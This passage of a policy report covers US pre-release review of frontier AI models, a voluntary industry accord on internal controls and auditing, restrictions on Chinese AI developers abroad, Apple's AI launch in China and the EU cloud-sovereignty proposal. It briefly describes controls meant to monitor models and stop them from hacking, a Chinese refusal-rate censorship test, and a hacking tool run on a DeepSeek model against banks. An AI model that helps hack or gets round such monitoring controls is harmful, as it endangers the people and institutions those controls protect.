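The administration finished the review framework by early August and decided not to publish it. Trump had classified the hacking benchmark but not the framework. A White House official said the government would not "broadcast" a document merely because it was unclassified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

Officials presented the framework to leading AI companies on 4 August. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to it. However, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026), none had publicly described a final agreement by 12 August. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already sent joint comments on a draft. Among other things, they reportedly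 asked to keep running A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product, without government interference during development.

People briefed on the meetings described the main terms in Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). The framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. During the 30-day review, the developer must store the model in a high-security environment, log everyone who uses it and limit its own employees' access. These requirements could hinder a company that uses unreleased models in its own work. Officials from several agencies conduct the review and have encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release. Reviewers can then test near-final safeguards, but the developer has little time to fix a serious problem before launch.

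Open-weight models are exempt. Nolan points out that this leaves out the Chinese open-weight models that worry Washington most, though a voluntary American review could hardly have covered them anyway. The exemption is harder to justify for American developers, because nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, whereas Anthropic could switch Fable 5 off. Small open-weight developers also have reservations about the exemption, because customers may prefer closed models that appear to have government approval.

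Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the secrecy favours the large companies that have read the rules. Campus Technology gives the best defence of the secrecy, which is that a published hacking benchmark could help attackers improve their own systems. That is a good reason to hide the test questions, but not to hide how the review works or who takes part in it. On 9 September a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the framework, in a letter released by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The framework was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026) called the process a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*.

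It is uncertain whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 went through this review. The June order provides for nondisclosure terms, so the government might not announce that it had examined a model. Astra was an obvious candidate because it was the first model that OpenAI placed at the critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI also released it in September much as it had released GPT-5.6, first to a limited set of organisations and within days to paying ChatGPT customers. But Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) attributes an earlier slowdown to OpenAI's own decision to add safety testing, so the staged launch is not good evidence of another government request.

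### The accord of 29 September

Trump and six technology executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* names the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI. They promised four layers of control over their own models, none of which involves government review before release.

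On 3 December, the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on dates for these promises, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

| Promise | Date |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor models for cyber, biological and chemical risks and stop them from hacking | Process announced by 31 December 2026, minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
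| An internal team that checks the controls | 31 December 2026 |
| An independent external auditor or evaluator | 31 December 2026 |
| An independent board committee that oversees the rest | Aims to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

The external auditor is probably the most useful addition, since developers already test their own models. But the accord does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or a common testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains, so two companies could pass quite different audits. The auditors also assess only whether the controls "are operating as intended", in the wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). A weak control that worked as designed would therefore pass. The companies have promised to meet regularly to develop shared standards, which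 could give auditors firmer criteria.

The accord has no legal force. Trump called the approach "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), and the signatories wrote only that it "may make sense" to put the steps into law later. If a company misses a deadline, its own board committee should be the first to object.

The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October, is now responsible for AI policy within the government. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). According to Crowell & Moring, it will coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days (by about 1 February 2027). That is one day after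 the last of the companies' deadlines, so the report could be an early public test of whether the companies kept their promises.

### Did the companies buy predictability or accept a licence?

The companies clearly wanted predictability. OpenAI asked for a repeatable process, and other developers wanted to know early which of their models the framework would cover. They got some of what they wanted, since the review period is 30 days rather than 90 and GPT-5.6 came out about when Altman had hoped. But Anthropic had also let officials test Fable 5 before its release, and Lutnick still stopped it. As long as the key terms are undefined and the government can send an export letter at any time, a company that cooperates earns goodwill and a hearing but can't know the outcome in advance.

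Critics say the companies accepted licensing without a law. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, quoted by Nolan, calls the framework a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Under licensing, companies must apply, officials can refuse, and anyone who goes ahead without permission faces a penalty. The GPT-5.6 release came close to this, since OpenAI submitted the model and held back the general release while officials tested it. Anthropic's case had also just shown what the government might do to a company that displeased it. As the White House says, no law required permission, but that does not explain why OpenAI agreed to an arrangement it openly disliked.

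Some evidence also counts against the critics. OpenAI had offered to cooperate before Lutnick acted against Anthropic, and because it never refused, it is unknown whether officials would have blocked GPT-5.6. Licensing fairly describes what happened in June and July, but not the September accord, which lets companies choose their own auditors and release models without anyone's approval.

The American AI Security Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives on 10 November, would set a deadline for government review, which companies lack under the informal system. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that developers would have to submit covered models to the National Security Agency and would generally have to follow its recommendations before release. The agency would have 30 days, with one possible 30-day extension. If the government missed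 its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

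## Chinese AI developers in foreign markets

A Chinese AI developer can lose access to a foreign market because of a decision made there or in Beijing. Foreign officials fear that the Chinese government could obtain customers' data or influence a model's answers, while Chinese officials fear losing technology and the people who create it. By late 2026, several governments had banned DeepSeek in their own offices, yet American companies were building products on Chinese models that anyone can download. The Chinese government had also made Meta give up Manus, a start-up that had moved from China to Singapore.

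### The bans on DeepSeek

DeepSeek's chatbot reached the top of Apple's American download chart in January 2025, and governments began restricting it within days.

| Government | Measure | Legal ground |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | Privacy regulator orders DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data (January 2025) | The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) |
| Taiwan | Government bars its agencies from using DeepSeek (early 2025) | Government rules on products that endanger national cybersecurity |
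| Australia | Agencies must remove DeepSeek from official devices and systems (February 2025) | Direction under the Protective Security Policy Framework |
| South Korea | Ministries block access, and the privacy regulator gets downloads suspended (February 2025) | Ministries' own security rules, and the Personal Information Protection Act |
| United States | Civilian agencies must remove DeepSeek and stop buying it (July 2026) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |

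Italy's regulator had asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected and where it stored them. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. But the GDPR covers any company that offers services to people in the European Union, wherever it is based. The regulator issued its order two days after sending its questions.

DeepSeek cooperated more in South Korea. It admitted that it had neglected parts of Korean privacy law and suspended new downloads on the regulator's recommendation. The regulator later found that the company had sent users' data abroad without their consent, including the text of their questions, which went to an affiliate of ByteDance. DeepSeek revised its privacy policy, and downloads resumed at the end of April 2025. Officials in Taiwan and Australia objected to the Chinese government's power over the company, which a new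 privacy policy would not have changed.

The Commerce Department, the Navy and several states were the first in the United States to restrict DeepSeek. Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) reports that Virginia's governor also barred people from using it over the state's wireless networks. On 24 July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security ordered all civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products. It acted on an interagency council's recommendation, using a different provision of the same 2018 act that the Pentagon had used against Anthropic.

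DHS published the order on 20 October, 88 days after it took effect. Agencies had 60 days from the signing to request an exception, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026), so the deadline passed before the order was public. As in Anthropic's case, contractors must look for and report DeepSeek products, including any their subcontractors supply, according to Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026).

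The order for civilian agencies also covers other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". The Pentagon and the director of national intelligence issued parallel orders with narrower definitions and no stated reasons, according to Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026).

Most of DHS's reasons concern DeepSeek's app and its servers in China. An agency that ran a downloaded copy of the model on its own computers would send no data to DeepSeek. DHS added that the models themselves might contain malware, but IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) reports that DHS cited research on flaws in the iPhone app, which is weak evidence about the models' weights.

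Censorship is a better reason to distrust a downloaded copy, because training can build it into the weights. A House investigation in 2025 found that DeepSeek's chatbot altered or suppressed 85 per cent of its answers on topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, according to Mintz's *House Select Committee Publishes Report On DeepSeek* (2025). This matters much more to an agency that studies China than to one that uses the model to sort invoices.

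### Zhipu and the sanctions that did not follow

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added Zhipu, a Beijing developer also known as Z.ai, to the Entity List in January 2025, saying that the company's AI research advanced China's military modernisation. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis and would have little effect on the company. The listing restricts only exports to Zhipu, so Americans may still download its models.

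Zhipu has remained competitive. According to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), the National Institute of Standards and Technology found in September 2026 that Zhipu's newest model had the strongest hacking abilities of any open-weight model so far. An American developer judged the model comparable to Mythos Preview at building complete exploits. Zhipu reached this level 20 months after BIS imposed the listing, though it might have done even better without it.

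American officials have considered acting against other Chinese developers. In April 2025 the New York Times reported that the Trump administration was weighing penalties that would cut DeepSeek off from American technology. In July 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government could sanction Chinese companies that stole intellectual property by training on American models. Sanctions could go further than an Entity List entry by barring Americans from doing any business with a company. As of late 2026, officials had not imposed such sanctions, according to a Reuters report carried by Hindustan Times.

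### Why open-weight models are hard to exclude

Someone who uses DeepSeek's app deals with a company in China. A business that uses a Chinese open-weight model may never contact the developer:

1. The developer publishes the weights, and people around the world copy them.
2. An American hosting company runs a copy on its own servers and charges for access.
3. The business sends its requests to that host. It can also run the model itself, train it further on its own data and give the result a new name.

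Once someone in the United States has downloaded a Chinese model's weights, others there can copy and run them without anything else crossing a border. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam 2026) points out that even developers lose control of weights once they publish them. The Commerce Department might be able to prohibit Americans from using Chinese open-weight models under the 2019 executive order on technology from foreign adversaries, which covers use as well as purchase. To enforce a ban, it would still have to find the copies, and researchers who share the weights could make a free-speech argument like the one Daniel Bernstein made against export controls on encryption code.

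Price is a large part of the appeal of Chinese models. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that American models can cost up to 30 times as much as Chinese ones for the same amount of text. It also cites data from OpenRouter, an American service that passes requests to many models, showing that 60 per cent of its American traffic in August 2026 went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. OpenRouter probably attracts developers who compare prices, so the share across the whole economy may be lower, but its data exclude companies that run open-weight models on their own machines.

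Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen in its customer-service agent. Its chief executive, Brian Chesky, called the model "fast and cheap" (Jones, 2026, *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*). Airbnb says it relies mostly on American models and runs the Chinese ones only through approved American hosts. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5 from the Beijing developer Moonshot AI, and disclosed this only after the release. DoorDash, a food delivery company, uses Kimi for some internal tasks. Reuters reported in September that a federal website for searching proposed regulations also used an Alibaba model.

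### The House report and the disclosure plan

Two Republican committee chairmen in the House, Andrew Garbarino (Homeland Security) and John Moolenaar (the select committee on China), began investigating Airbnb and Anysphere in April 2026. At first they blamed the companies. Moolenaar said their decisions to build on Chinese models "threaten critical infrastructure Americans use every day", according to IANS's *US probes firms using Chinese AI, citing data exposure, censorship risks*. By July the chairmen were more understanding, and accepted in a letter to DoorDash that Chinese models gave companies lower costs and an alternative to relying on a few American suppliers. The letter was announced in the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026).

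The report came out on 20 November. The accompanying press release, the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), accuses China of trying to get American companies "addicted" to its models. Lutnick had used the same word when defending sales of Nvidia's chips to China.

The report has 12 recommendations, and Congress has not enacted any of them. According to Yeni Safak, they include proposals to:

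- ban Chinese models from federal systems and federal contract work, and remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure
- stop recipients of federal cybersecurity grants from spending the money on Chinese models
- set standards for identifying a model's origin, with an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product
- create a channel for intelligence on AI threats and an independent board to investigate serious AI-related cyber incidents
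- act against unauthorised training on American models, and examine sales of American training data to Chinese developers
- start a national programme to develop American open-weight models

The last proposal would give companies an alternative to Chinese models. According to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*, it would combine public computing power, shared facilities for testing models and lawful access to American frontier models for training. American industry had asked for such support. In August, Microsoft (2026) published an industry letter arguing that American leadership in AI depends more on a strong open ecosystem than on any single frontier model.

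The chairmen compare Chinese models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Small American telephone companies bought that equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The comparison works well for tracing, since a model can end up inside other products under another name, which makes it harder to find than a radio on a tower. It works less well for the cost of removal, because a company can often switch models without buying equipment. The chairmen estimate that replacing a model can take months, while replacing the Huawei equipment took years.

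The investigators found no cyber attack or leak caused by the three companies' use of Chinese models. Uren calls the report's account of the security risks "handwavy" and notes that DoorDash already treats the models' outputs as untrusted and checks the model files for tampering. The chairmen point to South Korea, where an attacker reportedly used a hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model to break into several large banks in the autumn of 2026. Such attacks are a serious danger of publishing a capable model, but hackers could still download the DeepSeek model if Airbnb stopped using Qwen.

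Three people told Reuters that Trump administration officials at the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed a milder measure, which would make companies state on their websites that they use Chinese models. The aim was to discourage use without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea had much support. Officials would also have to decide how much extra training turns a Chinese model into an American one, which is hard for outsiders to tell, as Composer 2 shows.

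Publicity may already be discouraging the use of Chinese models. Cursor told the committees that it would "explore phasing out" Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk. It also has a commercial reason to do so, since SpaceX, which bought it in August, develops the competing Grok models.

### Claims about training on American models

American officials and companies accuse Chinese developers of distillation, which means training their models on American models' answers. If the accusation is true, Chinese models are cheap partly because American companies paid for some of the research.

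In its 2025 report, the House Select Committee on the CCP judged it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation. Anthropic made more specific claims in February 2026, saying that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had exchanged more than 16 million messages with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cyber defence agency CISA named those three companies along with Alibaba, StepFun and Zhipu, and said that the Chinese government was probably aware of the activity.

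Outsiders can't check most of this evidence. Anthropic holds the account records behind its claims and competes with the companies it accuses, and the House report has a classified annex. The agencies' warning makes the accusations more credible, although the agencies may have relied partly on records from the same American companies.

DeepSeek has denied part of the charge, saying in material published with its 2025 *Nature* paper that it had not trained R1, its reasoning model, on answers from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that it had trained R1's base model on web pages, some of which contained AI-generated text. Asked about the disclosure plan, the Chinese embassy in Washington said Beijing opposed politicising technology and would protect its companies' lawful rights.

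Distillation is also unlikely to explain all of China's progress. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* argues that it can improve a model only so far, and that Chinese developers have published genuine innovations that American researchers recognise. The small number of exchanges that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek is consistent with this view, though the 13 million it attributes to MiniMax are harder to dismiss.

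Distillation can breach an American company's terms of service, and using false accounts may be fraud, but it is legally unclear whether a company owns its model's answers. The dispute still matters for market access because officials can cite it as a reason for sanctions without showing that a Chinese model is dangerous to its users.

### What Beijing controls at home

China has several ways to stop AI technology from leaving the country, including its export catalogue and security reviews of foreign investment under rules in force since January 2021. The office for these reviews is in the National Development and Reform Commission, the country's main economic planning agency.

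Chinese officials also restrict travel, mostly without published rules. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that they had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly because they feared the visitors would reveal confidential information. The Information reported soon afterwards that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. Because such guidance is informal, researchers who receive it have no clear decision to appeal.

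For now, these controls mostly do not restrict open-weight releases. Beijing supports these releases, and China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", according to the House report. But Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. That would protect the technology but lose foreign users gained through open release.

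### Manus and Meta

Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as browsing the web and writing reports with little supervision. Butterfly Effect launched it in March 2025, when the company had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. That summer the company moved to Singapore and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). It also stopped serving customers in China.

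American rules restrict investment in Chinese AI companies, and Beijing closely supervises companies at home. Moving abroad seemed to solve both problems, and investors call this strategy "Singapore-washing". The strategy worked at first. *Meta Thought It Had a $2 Billion Deal for AI Startup Manus* (Small, 2026) reports that Manus reached $100 million in annual recurring revenue within eight months of its launch. On 29 December 2025, Meta announced that it was buying the company, for about $2 billion according to press reports.

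Chinese officials began investigating whether the sale of Manus violated export control and technology transfer rules, and reportedly prevented two of the founders from leaving China. On 27 April 2026, the foreign investment review office prohibited the acquisition and ordered the parties to reverse it, according to *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

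The inquiry had started with exports, but the decision was based on investment rules, even though Meta was buying a company based in Singapore. The commission announced the decision in a brief statement, so other founders can only guess what connection to China is enough for those rules to apply. Officials presumably counted the technology the founders had developed in Beijing and Wuhan as a connection. Singapore's government said the affair had not broken its laws and that it respected other countries' security concerns, according to a headline from the Chinese financial news outlet Caixin.

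Meta complied. It earned more than $18 billion from advertisers in China in 2024, which gave it a reason to avoid a dispute over a $2 billion purchase. Manus's earlier shareholders bought it back for the same $2 billion. Caixin's *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026) reports that they included Tencent, ZhenFund and HSG, the venture capital firm formerly called Sequoia China. Manus deleted some users' data from when Meta owned it and resumed business as an independent company on 1 September, with its founders in charge.

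The founders do not seem to have lost much money. In October Manus raised more than $500 million from investors led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital, and press reports valued it at $4 billion, twice Meta's price. The two founders had appeared at a product launch in Singapore in September, according to Boursorama's *La start-up d'IA Manus lève plus de 500 millions de dollars* (2026).

Manus is now more closely tied to China than it was before its sale to Meta. In June its investors considered turning it into a joint venture incorporated in China, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). Manus has since begun hiring a team to build products for the Chinese market, which it had left a year earlier (Global Times' *Manus builds China team, pushes for domestic comeback after Meta acquisition unwound*).

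### Which changes have worked

| What the firm changes | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | Manus moves to Singapore | It sells abroad, but Beijing blocks its sale to Meta |
| Hosting | American hosts run Qwen for Airbnb | Customers' data stay out of China, but Congress still objects |
| Ownership | ByteDance keeps under 20 per cent of TikTok's American business | TikTok stays in the United States |
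| Open release | DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Zhipu publish weights | Wide use by American companies, which need not pay the developer |
| Local partner | Moonshot supplies Anysphere through Fireworks, an American host | Cursor builds on Kimi, then considers dropping it |

Chinese developers have been most successful at getting their models into use abroad by releasing the weights openly and having American companies host them. This addresses the concern that user data could reach China, and it leaves officials no shipment to stop. It does much less to raise revenue, because a host can run the weights without buying anything from the developer. Some developers now require large commercial users to negotiate separate licences. These could bring in money, but they also make the models less attractive and create a commercial relationship that American officials could prohibit.

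Moving its headquarters abroad achieves little for a Chinese company if its owners stay the same. American limits on chip sales and rentals still apply, and Anthropic refuses customers under Chinese control wherever they are based. Beijing may also claim authority over a company after it leaves, as the Manus case shows. HeyGen, which makes AI video software, had more success. It moved from Shenzhen to Los Angeles, and its Chinese investors reportedly sold their shares to American investors, without any public objection from Beijing. HeyGen was still small when it made the change, and it did not sell itself to one of America's largest technology companies.

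ByteDance has gone furthest to keep its access to a foreign market. In January 2026 it transferred TikTok's American business to a joint venture majority-owned by other investors, including Oracle and the Emirati investment company MGX. To keep its access to American users, ByteDance had to give up control of the business that serves them and get approval from both the American and Chinese governments. A smaller developer could rarely expect either government to spend years negotiating over its future.

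## American AI services in China and Europe

American developers do not offer their chatbots in mainland China. Chinese rules would require them to censor answers, and OpenAI and Anthropic have also chosen not to serve Chinese customers. Apple offers AI there by building Chinese models into its phones. In Europe, American companies supply most cloud computing and many of the leading AI models, and governments worry that the US government could cut off access. This happened in June 2026, when Anthropic switched off Fable 5.

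### What China requires of a public AI service

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023 and cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and keep out prohibited content, such as material that incites subversion or damages the country's image. Providers of services that could influence public opinion, which include almost any chatbot, must also pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration.

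In February 2024 China's cybersecurity standards committee turned these duties into a test. A model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of forbidden questions. It may refuse at most 5 per cent of a second sample, which includes permitted questions about China's political system and history, so a developer can't pass by making the model refuse everything political. The committee also told companies that build on another developer's model to choose a registered one.

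An American developer could probably train a model to meet China's censorship requirements, but Chinese regulators would then hold it responsible for what the model wrote, and it would face criticism at home for the censorship. China also limits foreign companies' ownership of the telecommunications licences that online services there need. OpenAI and Anthropic have never listed China among the places they serve, and China's network filters block ChatGPT.

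The measures exempt AI that a company uses internally without offering it to the public. Chinese businesses could therefore use American models through an API, a connection that lets one program send requests to another, until the American developers cut off their access.

### Apple's Chinese version

Apple Intelligence is a set of AI features for Apple's devices, such as tools that rewrite a message or remove an object from a photo. Apple announced it in 2024 but could not launch it in China without approval. In February 2025 Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, confirmed that Apple would use Alibaba's AI in its phones in China.

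The biggest change in the Chinese version of Apple Intelligence is the model. Apple rebuilt the suite on Google's Gemini models, according to The Straits Times' *Apple gets long-awaited approval for Alibaba-powered iPhone AI tools in China*. In China, however, Alibaba's Qwen handles the most complex work, including writing and analyzing photos and documents. Users connect to Qwen with their own account or through Apple's sign-in service, according to Letem světem Applem's *Kdy vyjde iOS 27.3 Beta 1* (2026). The Chinese version leaves out Siri AI, the assistant Apple unveiled in June 2026, according to Appleosophy's *Apple Intelligence Is Coming to iPhone in China*.

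Apple's own models also need filtering in China. Under the plan reported in BGR's *Apple Intelligence Will Launch In China With Alibaba's New AI Model*, Alibaba would add a layer to the on-device models to censor material the government objects to, and Apple's Chinese iCloud partner would run the features that need a server. The plan covered only devices bought in China, so iPhones bought abroad would keep the original version.

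Apple later trained a separate language model for China with Alibaba's support, according to three people cited by Reuters (*Apple trains its own AI model for China market with Alibaba's support*, The Standard). Apple would be the first foreign company to offer its own model in China with Beijing's approval. Having its own model would give Apple more control over its product, but the model would have to follow the same content rules.

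Approval came in stages. In March 2026, some Chinese users briefly found Apple's AI features on their phones. Apple called this a glitch and said the launch depended on regulators (City News Service, *Apple says Chinese mainland iPhone AI rollout not official*). The Cyberspace Administration listed Apple's service on 15 July, along with services from Huawei and Xiaomi. In October, Alibaba's models were cleared for use in Apple Intelligence (Tate, 2026, *Alibaba AI models cleared for use in Apple Intelligence in China*). Apple released a test version on 4 November and planned the public release for December. The first release covers only iPhones, and other devices need further approvals.

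Early testers had mixed experiences, according to Global Times' *Apple rolls out beta update with Apple Intelligence for Chinese mainland market*. Some could not log in to Qwen, and others got Baidu search results from Siri when they expected a written answer. Some said that Siri ended the conversation if they declined to use Qwen. If that persists, Apple's customers in China will have to give up much of the product to avoid sharing requests with Alibaba.

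One of the main American objections concerned what Alibaba would learn from these users. The New York Times reported in May 2025 that White House officials and the House select committee on China had asked Apple what data it would share and what it would promise Chinese regulators. Apple's executives could not answer most of the questions. Officials also feared that the deal would help Alibaba improve its models, spread chatbots that follow Chinese censorship, and expose Apple to more demands under Chinese law.

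Alibaba could learn from many new users, but it already reaches Chinese consumers without Apple. The concern about Apple's exposure is harder to dismiss, because the company makes many of its products in China and each new service needs Beijing's continuing consent. American officials have not stopped the partnership.

Apple may need AI features in China less than the long negotiations suggest. MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Finally Cleared to Launch in China* (2026) reports that iPhone shipments there rose 24.4 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, before the launch, while the overall market shrank. Because people already buy the iPhone without these features, Apple can let Alibaba supply the model and still sell the phone. OpenAI does not have this option because its product is the model itself.

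### The companies that turned Chinese customers away

Although OpenAI did not serve China, developers there used its API through intermediaries and software that disguised their location. In June 2024 OpenAI emailed these users that it would block traffic from unsupported countries from 9 July. Alibaba, Baidu and Zhipu quickly offered them cheap or free help to switch. Microsoft, which also sells OpenAI's models, said that eligible business customers in China could still use them through its data centres outside China.

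Until September 2025, Chinese companies could get around Anthropic's ban on customers in China by signing up through subsidiaries in places such as Singapore. Anthropic then excluded any company more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in China or another unsupported country, wherever the customer operated. Anthropic argued that Chinese law could force such customers to share data or cooperate with the intelligence services, and that they could use Claude's answers to train competing models. The rule resembles the headquarters test that BIS uses for chips, although no American law required Anthropic to adopt it.

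An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the rule would cost revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars". In February 2026, during his dispute with the Pentagon, Dario Amodei put the amount at several hundred million dollars. Nobody outside the company has checked either figure. Anthropic's annualised revenue was more than $5 billion when it announced the rule, so a loss of $300 million would have been about 6 per cent of revenue.

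Giving up sales to Chinese companies also supported Anthropic's political position, since it would have been awkward to campaign against chip sales to China while selling Claude to Chinese companies. ByteDance's programming tool Trae stopped offering Claude in November 2025, which suggests that the rule had some effect. But the 24,000 fraudulent accounts that Anthropic later attributed to Chinese developers show how hard the rule is to enforce when customers lie about who they are.

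### Europe's dependence on American suppliers

The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), a legislative proposal of 3 June, estimates that three non-EU companies control over 70 per cent of the European cloud market. European providers' share fell from 29 per cent in 2017 to 15 per cent in 2022 and has not recovered. The Commission warns that foreign law may force a supplier to hand over European data, and that a decision by a foreign government or company may interrupt the service.

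The first danger comes mainly from the CLOUD Act of 2018, which requires American companies to give US authorities data they control, even if they store it abroad. The second became more plausible in 2025, after Trump sanctioned the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court. The Associated Press reported that the prosecutor had lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court itself.

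Some European institutions had begun to change suppliers before the proposal. *EU Unveils Sweeping Tech Sovereignty Push, Balancing Autonomy with Openness* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that the European Parliament was changing its default search engine from Google to the French Qwant, and that the Netherlands had blocked the American takeover of a company that runs its digital identity system.

The proposed act would sort cloud services for public bodies into four levels. Mondaq's *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* summarises the requirements:

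| Level | Main requirement | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Data stays on infrastructure in the EU | Provider's own assessment |
| 2 | Demonstrated independence from non-EU countries, and a transparent software supply chain | Independent audit |
| 3 | EU ownership and control, with citizenship criteria for staff | Independent audit |
| 4 | Full control of the software supply chain, with no foreign interference | Independent audit |

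Every public body would have to use at least level 1, which American companies can meet from their European data centres. More sensitive work, such as policing and defence, would need a higher level. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the CLOUD Act made the stricter levels "difficult to reach" for American suppliers. But the Commission could recognise non-EU providers at level 3, and it estimates that only 1 per cent of public services need level 4.

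The preference for European suppliers in ordinary tenders is also mild. Techzine's *EU cloud plans in CADA are ambitious, but spare the US* calculates that only 15 of 120 award points serve purely to favour European suppliers, so an American bidder with a clearly better or cheaper service could still win. Public bodies could also keep their current supplier if the alternatives cost disproportionately more. Governments would aim to award a quarter of their cloud and AI purchases to innovative small companies. The Commission could buy services for several countries together, which might give a European supplier orders large enough to grow.

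American companies still oppose the plan. *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (Peters, 2026) gives the view of CCIA, a technology trade association. Bitkom, a German industry body, is more favorable in its *Cloud AI Development Act*, but wants the scheme to stay open to trusted partners. Open Future's *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026) makes the opposite criticism, arguing that the act would more likely preserve the status quo, partly because it treats dependence as a problem of information security. Both complaints have some basis, since the upper levels would shut out many American services but would cover a small part of the market.

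The act was also still a proposal on 18 November, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026). Legislators aim to adopt it in late 2027, and it would apply a year after entering into force, so public buyers would probably not have to follow it before the end of 2028. Raconteur's *EU Cloud and AI Development Act* notes that the proposal leaves open whether the requirements will differ for access to AI models. A European-owned cloud could still lose access to an American model it offers customers.

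Governments have also supported European developers, above all Mistral, a Paris company that makes open-weight and closed models. France's state investment bank is a shareholder, and the French armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with the company in January 2026. In November 2025, France and Germany announced plans to use AI from Mistral and the German software company SAP in public administration. Private investment has been more important, including €1.3 billion from the Dutch company ASML in September 2025.

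The EU separately plans to help finance up to five "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. No European company sells chips comparable to Nvidia's, so these projects could reduce dependence on American models while increasing dependence on Nvidia. The AI Diffusion Rule showed the risk of relying on American chips by putting only ten of the EU's 27 members in the tier with few restrictions on chip purchases.

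### The reaction to Fable 5's withdrawal

The Commission published its proposal nine days before the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models. The order gave its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, a new example of why the Commission wanted the law. He said that emergency measures should not discriminate against partners (Euronews, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026) and called the problem a "shared challenge".

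National politicians were blunter in the reactions collected in Antena 3's *Politicienii europeni, după blocarea accesului la Anthropic*. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, said a country that depends on others for its technology can lose its connection overnight, and named Mistral among the companies France should build on. Geert Wilders, the Dutch far-right leader, wrote that he wanted Fable 5 back and urged the Netherlands to speed up work on its own models. Al Carns, a British member of parliament who had just resigned as armed forces minister, said British hospitals had been piloting Fable 5, though any pilot can't have got far because the model had been public for only three days.

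The practical damage was limited for the same reason. Few organisations could have come to rely on the new model, and older ones such as Opus 4.8 stayed available, as Techzine's *EU investigates control directive of Anthropic AI models* reports. A similar order against a model that hospitals or banks had used for a year would be much more serious.

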